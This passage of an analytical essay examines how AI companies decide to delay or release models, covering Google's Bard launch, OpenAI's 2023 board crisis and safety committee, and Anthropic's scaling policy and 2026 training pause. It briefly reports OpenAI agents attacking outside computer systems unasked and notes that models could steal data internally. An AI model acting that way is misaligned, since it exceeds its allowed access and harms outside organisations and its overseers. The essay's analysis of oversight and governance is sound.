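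Pichai's later account partly supports this explanation. He said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, and that in 2022 it was not yet good enough for people to have "been okay with Google putting out that product". This account suits him because it makes the delay sound short and deliberate, but it matches what he told employees at the time. Google also told the *Wall Street Journal* that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that the excitement about chatbots had made the company want testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

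Google's haste is harder to explain by demand alone. If managers had only learned that people wanted chatbots, they could have taken another week to check an advertisement. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, which suggests that managers also feared looking idle, although they would have had a commercial reason to hurry if they expected to lose users to Bing. New information about demand probably explains most of the decision to release a chatbot, and the inaction effect may explain some of the rush.

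Acting after a loss did not protect Google's managers from criticism either. But employees judged the launch knowing how it had gone, and some might have called the same timetable decisive if the demonstration had impressed people.

### What the wait cost

By late 2025 Google had caught up. It released the widely praised Gemini 3 model, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" of his own. The Gemini app had reached a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's search business, which ChatGPT had seemed to threaten, took in $63 billion from July to September 2026. In January 2023 the *New York Times* had put its annual revenue at $149 billion.

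The delay therefore hurt Google far less than many people feared in December 2022. The code red may be one reason Google recovered, so the alarm was not necessarily irrational. Few companies could have caught up this way, because few have Google's money, researchers and existing users. Google may still have lost the chance to own the best-known chatbot. In late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had 650 million monthly users. Nobody can say how those figures would look if Google had released LaMDA in 2021.

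The harm that waiting prevented is just as hard to measure, but Character's history gives some indication of it. There, De Freitas and Shazeer could release the kind of chatbot that Google had held back. Families later sued the company over the suicides of teenagers who had used its chatbots. They also sued Google, which had rehired both founders in 2024.

Google again faced criticism for lateness in 2026. In August, with Gemini 3.5 Pro still unreleased, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and became the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean left to start a company. Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news, according to *Google AI leadership overhaul sees top researchers exit* (Aaj News, 2026). *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) emphasizes missed deadlines, but the timing alone does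 not prove that they were why Hassabis lost the job.

Google soon had a stronger model. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Gemini 4 Carbon topped one AI index by late October. But Alphabet's shares fell about 9% in after-hours trading on 28 October because revenue had grown by 25%, less than investors had expected, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Alphabet reports 25% rise in third-quarter revenue to over $127 billion* (2026). The shares had fallen by the same percentage over Bard, but this time there was no embarrassing demonstration to explain the drop. Pichai, whom employees had questioned for waiting and then mocked for rushing, was still chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

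## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Alphabet's shareholders sold both when Google seemed slow and when it seemed careless. OpenAI's founders had tried to design a board that could withstand that kind of pressure from investors. On 17 November 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

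The directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. They were not deciding whether to release or pause a model, but the dismissal tested whether a board with no duty to enrich investors could take a step that threatened the company's growth.

### A board that investors could not vote out

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a company that could take investors' money, because training large models cost more than donors would give. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors had a duty to the mission but none to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but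 had no seat on the board.

Members of the public cannot sue an OpenAI director who neglects the mission to benefit humanity. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of the outsiders owned shares in OpenAI. In the threshold model, they should have had little to lose personally from delay, much like a drug regulator.

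McCauley later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". According to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of her testimony, she believed the structure also depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

### From Friday to Wednesday

The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. The board said a review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, who had chaired the board but had not known of the plan, quit the same day. So did three other staff, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

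Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had just promoted, was soon trying to rehire him. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

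On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees, and eventually nearly all of them, signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to outside investors.

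The letter accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, because the mission is to make the technology benefit humanity, whoever builds it. But it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

Sutskever changed sides that day. He said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). By Wednesday 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return under a new board chaired by the software executive Bret Taylor, with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo as its other members.

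Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, revealed the financial stakes for insiders. The share values below are from court testimony reported in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

| Director | Part in the dismissal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Altman** | Lost his job and board seat | Chief executive again within days; back on the board in March 2024 |
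| **Brockman** | Lost the chair; quit in protest | Returned as president; held shares worth about $30 billion in 2026 |
| **Sutskever** | Voted for it, then called for a reversal | Lost his board seat; left in 2024 and founded a rival; still held shares worth about $7 billion in 2026 |
| **D'Angelo** | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| **Toner** | Voted for it | Resigned from the board |
| **McCauley** | Voted for it | Resigned from the board |

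### Candour and safety

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that they ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as the cause. They also found that Altman had done nothing that required his removal.

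OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Nadella has since testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for a board under Altman and vetoed at least two, though he described Microsoft's input as suggestions. These facts justify some suspicion of the review, but the former directors agree with its central point, that the problem was trust.

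Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", not any one action, had led to the dismissal. According to Lopatto (2026), she learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and was unsurprised because the board was often poorly informed. She had said some of this on a podcast in 2024. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff. RTÉ reports that Sutskever testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for directors. Murati said Altman had told different people opposite things.

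Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with him against Musk in May 2026. But Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission for profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

Candour and safety are also harder to separate than WilmerHale's summary implies. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Asked to assume that this was true, David Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert paid by Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This standard, process accountability, would have required the directors to act before anyone was hurt.

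If a board cannot believe its chief executive, it cannot judge whether a model is ready. McCauley testified that the directors were worried about their oversight when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". By her account, they were trying to protect their ability to make later decisions about releases. This makes the dismissal more like a pause decision than the review suggests, although the board had no model release to decide on that week.

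### The act, the explanation or the preparation

Most of the criticism on record is about how the directors dismissed Altman. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to disclose. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports WilmerHale's finding that the board had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company and had not let Altman respond first. Even Sutskever, who still thinks there were grounds for removing Altman, criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice.

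Complaints about procedure are also convenient for people who disliked the decision. Microsoft had billions of dollars invested in OpenAI and would probably have objected to a well-run dismissal too. But Murati and Sutskever had serious complaints about Altman, and both wanted him back once the company seemed likely to fall apart. They were reacting more to the consequences of the dismissal than to the judgement behind it. Sutskever testified that he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". He also had a fortune at stake, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced him.

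The board's thin explanation made matters worse because OpenAI looked so successful. The directors were in the position of the football coach who changed a winning team. They thought they had seen serious trouble, but they gave no example of Altman's alleged dishonesty, so employees and investors, who had seen only success, had little reason to think anything needed fixing.

The directors kept their plan secret because, Toner said in 2024, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. Warning Microsoft or consulting the staff might have prevented the dismissal. Still, the directors could have written down their reasons in a form they could publish, taken better legal advice and found an interim chief executive who would support the decision beyond the first weekend.

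A fuller explanation probably would not have been enough. By May 2026, several of Altman's former colleagues had accused him of dishonesty in sworn testimony, and he kept his job. Taylor told the court that Altman had been forthright with the board and had exceeded his expectations. But by then OpenAI's for-profit arm was worth $850 billion, and outcome bias makes the leader of a successful company look like a good choice. Employees might have reacted differently if they had heard the same evidence in November 2023.

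The directors who voted to dismiss Altman were penalized unevenly. D'Angelo kept his seat, so the vote alone did not disqualify a director. Toner and McCauley lost theirs, and much of the press treated them as naive. But they had no shares in the company to lose, and WilmerHale accepted that the board had acted in good faith. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor on that finding.

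Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies cannot govern themselves reliably under the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate them. Taylor and Summers replied in the same publication that the review had rejected the idea that a safety concern had made Altman's removal necessary. Both claims can be true, because Taylor and Summers were addressing why the board acted, while Toner and McCauley were mainly concerned with why it lost.

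The board lost because OpenAI's structure protected directors from investors but not from everyone who shared the investors' interests. Employees held shares, and Microsoft supplied much of the computing power and could offer jobs to the whole staff. Although the directors could legally ignore both groups, they needed them to run OpenAI.

### If the directors had done nothing

If the board had instead kept Altman, and he had misled it about a later model that did serious harm, most people would have blamed Altman and the company first. The directors could have excused themselves by saying that he had deceived them, even though they already suspected him of deception when they kept him.

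Investors would initially have had no complaint if the board had kept Altman, because OpenAI was growing. If harm had later occurred, victims, journalists and the attorneys general of Delaware and California might have blamed the directors. Their best evidence would have been the memo about Altman that Sutskever had helped to draft for the board, which would show that the directors had been warned. After receiving it, the directors could no longer have pleaded ignorance, and critics could have treated inaction as the directors' decision. However, directors who discuss a warning in good faith usually have strong legal protection.

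According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, Sutskever gave his deposition in Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, nearly two years after the dismissal. Without that dispute between wealthy founders, the public might never have seen the evidence.

Even if the directors were quite worried, they were much more likely to be blamed for dismissing Altman than for keeping him. Suppose, using invented figures, that they saw a 20% chance that keeping him would lead to serious harm, and a 25% chance that people would then hold them responsible. Their chance of being blamed for keeping him would have been 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. If they dismissed him, they were nearly certain to be blamed within days. The later blame for keeping him would have had to be about 20 times as bad for both choices to have the same expected harm to the directors themselves.

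By that calculation, directors who cared only about their reputations would have left Altman in place. Four directors voted to remove him anyway. They may have cared more about the mission, or they may have failed to foresee the reaction, as WilmerHale concluded. If they did not foresee it, their vote is weaker evidence of courage, and the episode is more useful for predicting what the next board will expect.

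### The power to halt a release

OpenAI has since given a small group of directors explicit authority over releases. In September 2024 its Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight body, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Decoder, the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. D'Angelo was one of its first members.

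A restructuring in October 2025 turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that include these terms from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

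- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend the meetings and must receive the same information.

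The third condition matters most for blame. A chief executive who wants to launch can no longer rely on a passed test alone. Committee members can stop a model without proving that it has crossed a fixed line, so they don't bear the burden of proof that NASA put on Thiokol's engineers.

It is less clear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee stays silent. An approval right suggests that the company must wait until the committee agrees, as drug makers in the United States have had to wait for approval of new drugs since 1962, and Kolter has referred to a "final review" of models. But OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the right. The agreement also mentions halting releases but not training, although the committee oversees development too.

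Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and AI policy advocates, welcomes the committee's use of its powers but lacks details about when and why it used them.

Such requests harm a director far less than the dismissal harmed Toner and McCauley. If a model has no public launch date, the company can delay it by a few weeks without customers or investors noticing, and can present the new date as its own choice. The secrecy protects the committee from blame for needless delay, but it also prevents anyone from giving the committee credit or checking whether it gave way on a harder case.

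The committee's part in OpenAI's later pauses is uncertain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed a powerful model that summer but does not mention the committee, and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes another delay to concerns that researchers had raised. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had known of earlier failures. The directors of 2023 would have faced this kind of blame for inaction. It came within two months of the break-in, but only as questions, because the advocates had no evidence of what the committee knew.

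The committee depends on the company for information, as the old board did. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had their own staff. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and denies that safety concerns or speaking out were the reason.

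Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee that September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He became the committee's second member who does not also sit on the company's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI.

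Unlike the dismissal, no known request by the committee has yet put a large part of the company's value at risk. The 2025 conditions require directors to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions, but employees who own shares have no such duty and can still threaten to leave. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. After that, a long delay to an important model would affect the share price within hours, as Google's delay did in July 2026.

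## Anthropic: from an unreleased model in 2022 to a delayed one in 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose by 15.9% that day, whereas Alphabet's had fallen when Google postponed a model in July. Amodei and six colleagues had left OpenAI in 2020 to build AI more responsibly. Anthropic has since tried several ways to commit itself to caution, though it has weakened the best known of those commitments.

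### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the model for safety research because its leaders feared that a public release would set off a race to build more powerful systems. It released Claude in March 2023, when its lead over publicly available models had shrunk.

Amodei has since said that waiting probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He may be right, but OpenAI was better known and had more money, and nobody can say whether a chatbot from an unfamiliar company would have caught on in the same way. Anthropic was taking a risk. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and an early investor, told Bloomberg Businessweek that people used to assume it could never raise enough money to grow.

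Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 gained the public a few months at most, since ChatGPT started the race anyway. But ChatGPT's success also made Anthropic's restraint visible. As with Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, outsiders could see what happened when someone else chose differently. Without that comparison, the unreleased Claude would have been a research project unknown to customers.

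### A promise to stop

In 2022 the decision depended on the judgement of a few people. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set in advance some of the conditions for stopping. Anthropic modelled the policy's structure on the safety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

Anthropic periodically tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model at AI Safety Level 2 might give instructions, but they wouldn't be reliably more useful than what a search engine would find. A model at Level 3 could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge. Once a model reached Level 3, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against users tricking it into giving dangerous answers. Until those safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to weaken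 the model, block certain responses or not release it. If its models were improving faster than its safeguards, it also had to pause training more powerful ones. The policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI development threatened catastrophe.

A rule like this should change who gets blamed. A chief executive who pauses without one has to explain why the company is giving up revenue over a doubt. If the rule already exists, the executive who pauses is keeping a promise that investors could have read before they bought shares, and any employee or journalist can point out the breach if the company continues instead.

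The hypothetical executive in the threshold model would release at any risk up to 20%. Suppose a published rule doubles the executive's chance of being held responsible for a harm, from 25% to 50%, and halves the personal loss from delay, from 2 to 1. The threshold then falls to 1/(0.5 × 40), or 5%, which was the right threshold in that example.

This only works if the company can't easily escape the rule. Anthropic wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results, whereas a drug trial's monitoring board sees the deaths before the company does. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

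### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons. The company was days from releasing the model, rivals were rushing to release theirs, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. Staff who specialised in testing for such dangers were at a conference in Santa Cruz, where they ran tests in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei joined by video.

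The staff offered to work without sleep and finish in 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he answered, "If you do that, you will not do a good job". After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

Anthropic's chief executive slowed down employees who wanted to hurry, whereas managers at Thiokol had pressed engineers to drop their objection. The policy helped because it had already settled which ability mattered and what would follow if the model had it. Staff had to find out whether the model crossed the threshold, but they didn't have to argue during a launch about where to set it.

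The delay turned out to be unnecessary, but it was sensible given what Amodei knew. He called it "painful", though it lasted only days. We know about it mainly because he described it to a journalist, and the story made the company look good. It doesn't show what he would have done if the tests had gone badly and stronger safeguards had taken six months.

Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 with Level 3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Shortly before the release, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. The prospect of a pause had pushed Anthropic to build safeguards, as intended, but it may also have given the company a reason to make the standard easier to meet.

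### The promise rewritten

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

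Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its rivals continued. The company also argued that tests had been less clear-cut than it had hoped, that one company could not achieve the strongest security alone, and that governments had not stepped in. The argument about rivals has some force. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, the public suffers most of the harm anyway, and the more careful company loses its influence.

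But every company in a race can make that argument, and Anthropic knew it had competitors in 2023. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. NASA's O-ring problem built up this way. But Mulloy waived his launch constraint one flight at a time, whereas Anthropic publicly changed its constraint for all future models at once and gave its reasons. Still, a company that rewrites a rule between decisions is unlikely to get much blame, because no particular model is at issue and nobody has been hurt.

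The weaker rule may get more honest answers from the people running the tests, though less will depend on those answers. If crossing a threshold could shut down a company's main work, testers have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

| | What leads to a pause | Who decides | If rivals continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy of 2023** | A model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic, under its published rule | It pauses anyway, except in an extreme emergency |
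| **Revision of February 2026** | Anthropic's leaders think that it is ahead and that the risk is significant | Anthropic's leaders | It may continue once it is no longer clearly ahead |
| **Law that Amodei proposed in November 2026** | A model poses an unacceptable risk to the public | The US government | The law binds American rivals too |

### A release to a few

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It did not offer the model to the general public, but gave access to selected companies and organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had equally powerful tools. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

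In the threshold model, a company either releases or waits. A limited release falls in between. The company can show investors and staff that it isn't falling behind while keeping the model from most of the people who would misuse it. That makes caution much easier for the people in charge. It also makes the caution harder to interpret, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises it very effectively. In this case the danger was real, since software maintainers had actual flaws to fix.

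### November 2026

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out what Anthropic had done since then and what he wanted Congress to do.

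Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by six weeks, from November to January. Several news reports wrongly described this as a delay to a release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's passage about the delay. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment, meaning behaviour that matches human intentions and values, and better protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would have to copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

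Anthropic also paused the general release of finished frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Customers would not have noticed that restriction, but it matters for safety because a model can steal data or damage systems inside a company before the company releases it.

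Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait between training a model that goes beyond the current frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Weeks earlier, the company had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

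Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, crossing a threshold would have required the company to show that its safeguards were ready or stop. In November 2026, Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. Anthropic deserves some credit for delaying without being forced to, but it will also decide for itself when it has met that standard.

The embedded evaluators are a partial answer to that problem. METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei had explained in September why the company's own reports could not do this, although they run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The evaluators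 could see whether Anthropic uses the six weeks for security, but they can't order it to wait longer.

### How much the delay delays

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. He also said Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

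In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants a much longer slowdown, estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. Because Anthropic's other research would continue, the median effect of the pretraining delay in the project's model was only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. If a company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, the length that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

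These figures depend on uncertain forecasts, and they measure only time. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it didn't delay dangerous AI. Still, going by these figures, a delay can use up half of a company's lead while postponing dangerous AI by only about two days, so the company's loss is probably a poor guide to everyone else's benefit.

### Pauses by order

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Outside testers would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says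 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A government order to pause would affect blame more than any company policy can. Rivals would be under the same law, so an executive who paused would no longer risk being the only one to make that mistake, and investors could hardly punish anyone for obeying the law. Officials would be blamed instead for needless delay. They might then become as cautious as drug regulators, or rush decisions as FDA reviewers did when their funding depended on meeting deadlines.

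Much would depend on who carries the burden of proof. In June Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and said that the government should block models that do not meet high safety standards, which would require the company to show that it had met them. Anthropic circulated a narrower draft bill in October. According to Politico's summary, quoted in Merchant (2026), *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Officials would have to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Merchant, a critic of the industry, called the bill a bad joke.

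### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, rejects the whole approach. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models can't. For example, a hypothetical bill of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $100 million.

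Anthropic also had reasons to favor a slowdown. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A leading company may welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead.

Amodei doesn't seem to have answered Sacks directly on regulatory capture. In September he said that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture when it argues for regulation, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". He has a better answer to the question about permission, which is that Anthropic can slow itself down, and did, but only a law can make its rivals do the same. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, and chatbot subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement.

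Parts of the proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. In June Amodei wanted compulsory testing only for models above a certain amount of computing power, which would exclude most of the small models that worry Sacks. Established companies often hope that a federal law will override stricter state laws and protect those who comply from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei opposing both. Amodei thinks states should generally be free to go further and AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

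Regulatory capture also poorly explains the six-week delay, because the delay puts no burden on competitors, though it may have helped win support for a law that would. The motives can coexist, since a rule can be good for the public and convenient for the company that drafted it. Legislators would therefore do better to examine details such as the $1 billion threshold than Amodei's sincerity.

### Who rewarded the delay

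The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November looks like strong evidence against the idea that investors punish restraint. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $106.45, a rise that added about $190 billion to the company's value. Some analysts thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

Other events could also explain the rise. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, and *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) attributes some of the rise to bargain hunters. Alphabet gained 7.4% the same day. Anthropic's shares had already risen by about 11% on the Friday, before the essay appeared (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). On the Monday, Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a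 new way to attack encryption standards designed for the coming decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but investors may have bought shares because of the ability it revealed. We can conclude at most that the delay did not frighten investors.

Google's postponement in July was different because its AI model had missed its targets. In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, observers who see a leader stop assume that the leader had bad news. A company with strong products and a long record of talking about safety can offer another explanation. Restraint may therefore do the least harm to a company that is already winning. A struggling company that found the same danger would have more trouble convincing people of its reasons.

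Amodei has always intended restraint to benefit Anthropic commercially. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract staff and customers and rivals copy them to keep up. He asks recruits who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Among customers, the head of the insurer AIG said he chose Anthropic partly for its trustworthiness, although he meant accurate use of data more than protection from catastrophe. Anthropic has also advertised "AI that you can trust" on billboards in San Francisco.

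So the restraint is partly marketing, and Amodei would partly agree. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because a company that earns credit for waiting loses less by delaying, and so does its executive, which is what the executive in the threshold model needed. But the credit could become too large. If an executive gains more from announcing a delay than they lose from the delay itself, they benefit from announcing one whether or not the model is dangerous, and benefit most from delays that sound long and change little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham. The embedded evaluators may be able to settle the question.

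The people who care most about AI safety have been the hardest for Anthropic to impress. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on self-improving AI, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes both events. Mowshowitz objects that a company can't lead a race to the top without also speeding up the race to superintelligence. Politicians are also tiring of the warnings. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials saw the industry's leaders as a growing political liability.

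In 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave when the board put the company's growth at risk. VandeHei and Allen reported that by November 2026 many employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic believed their company's most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Leaders of either company may now lose employees by moving too fast as well as by slowing down.

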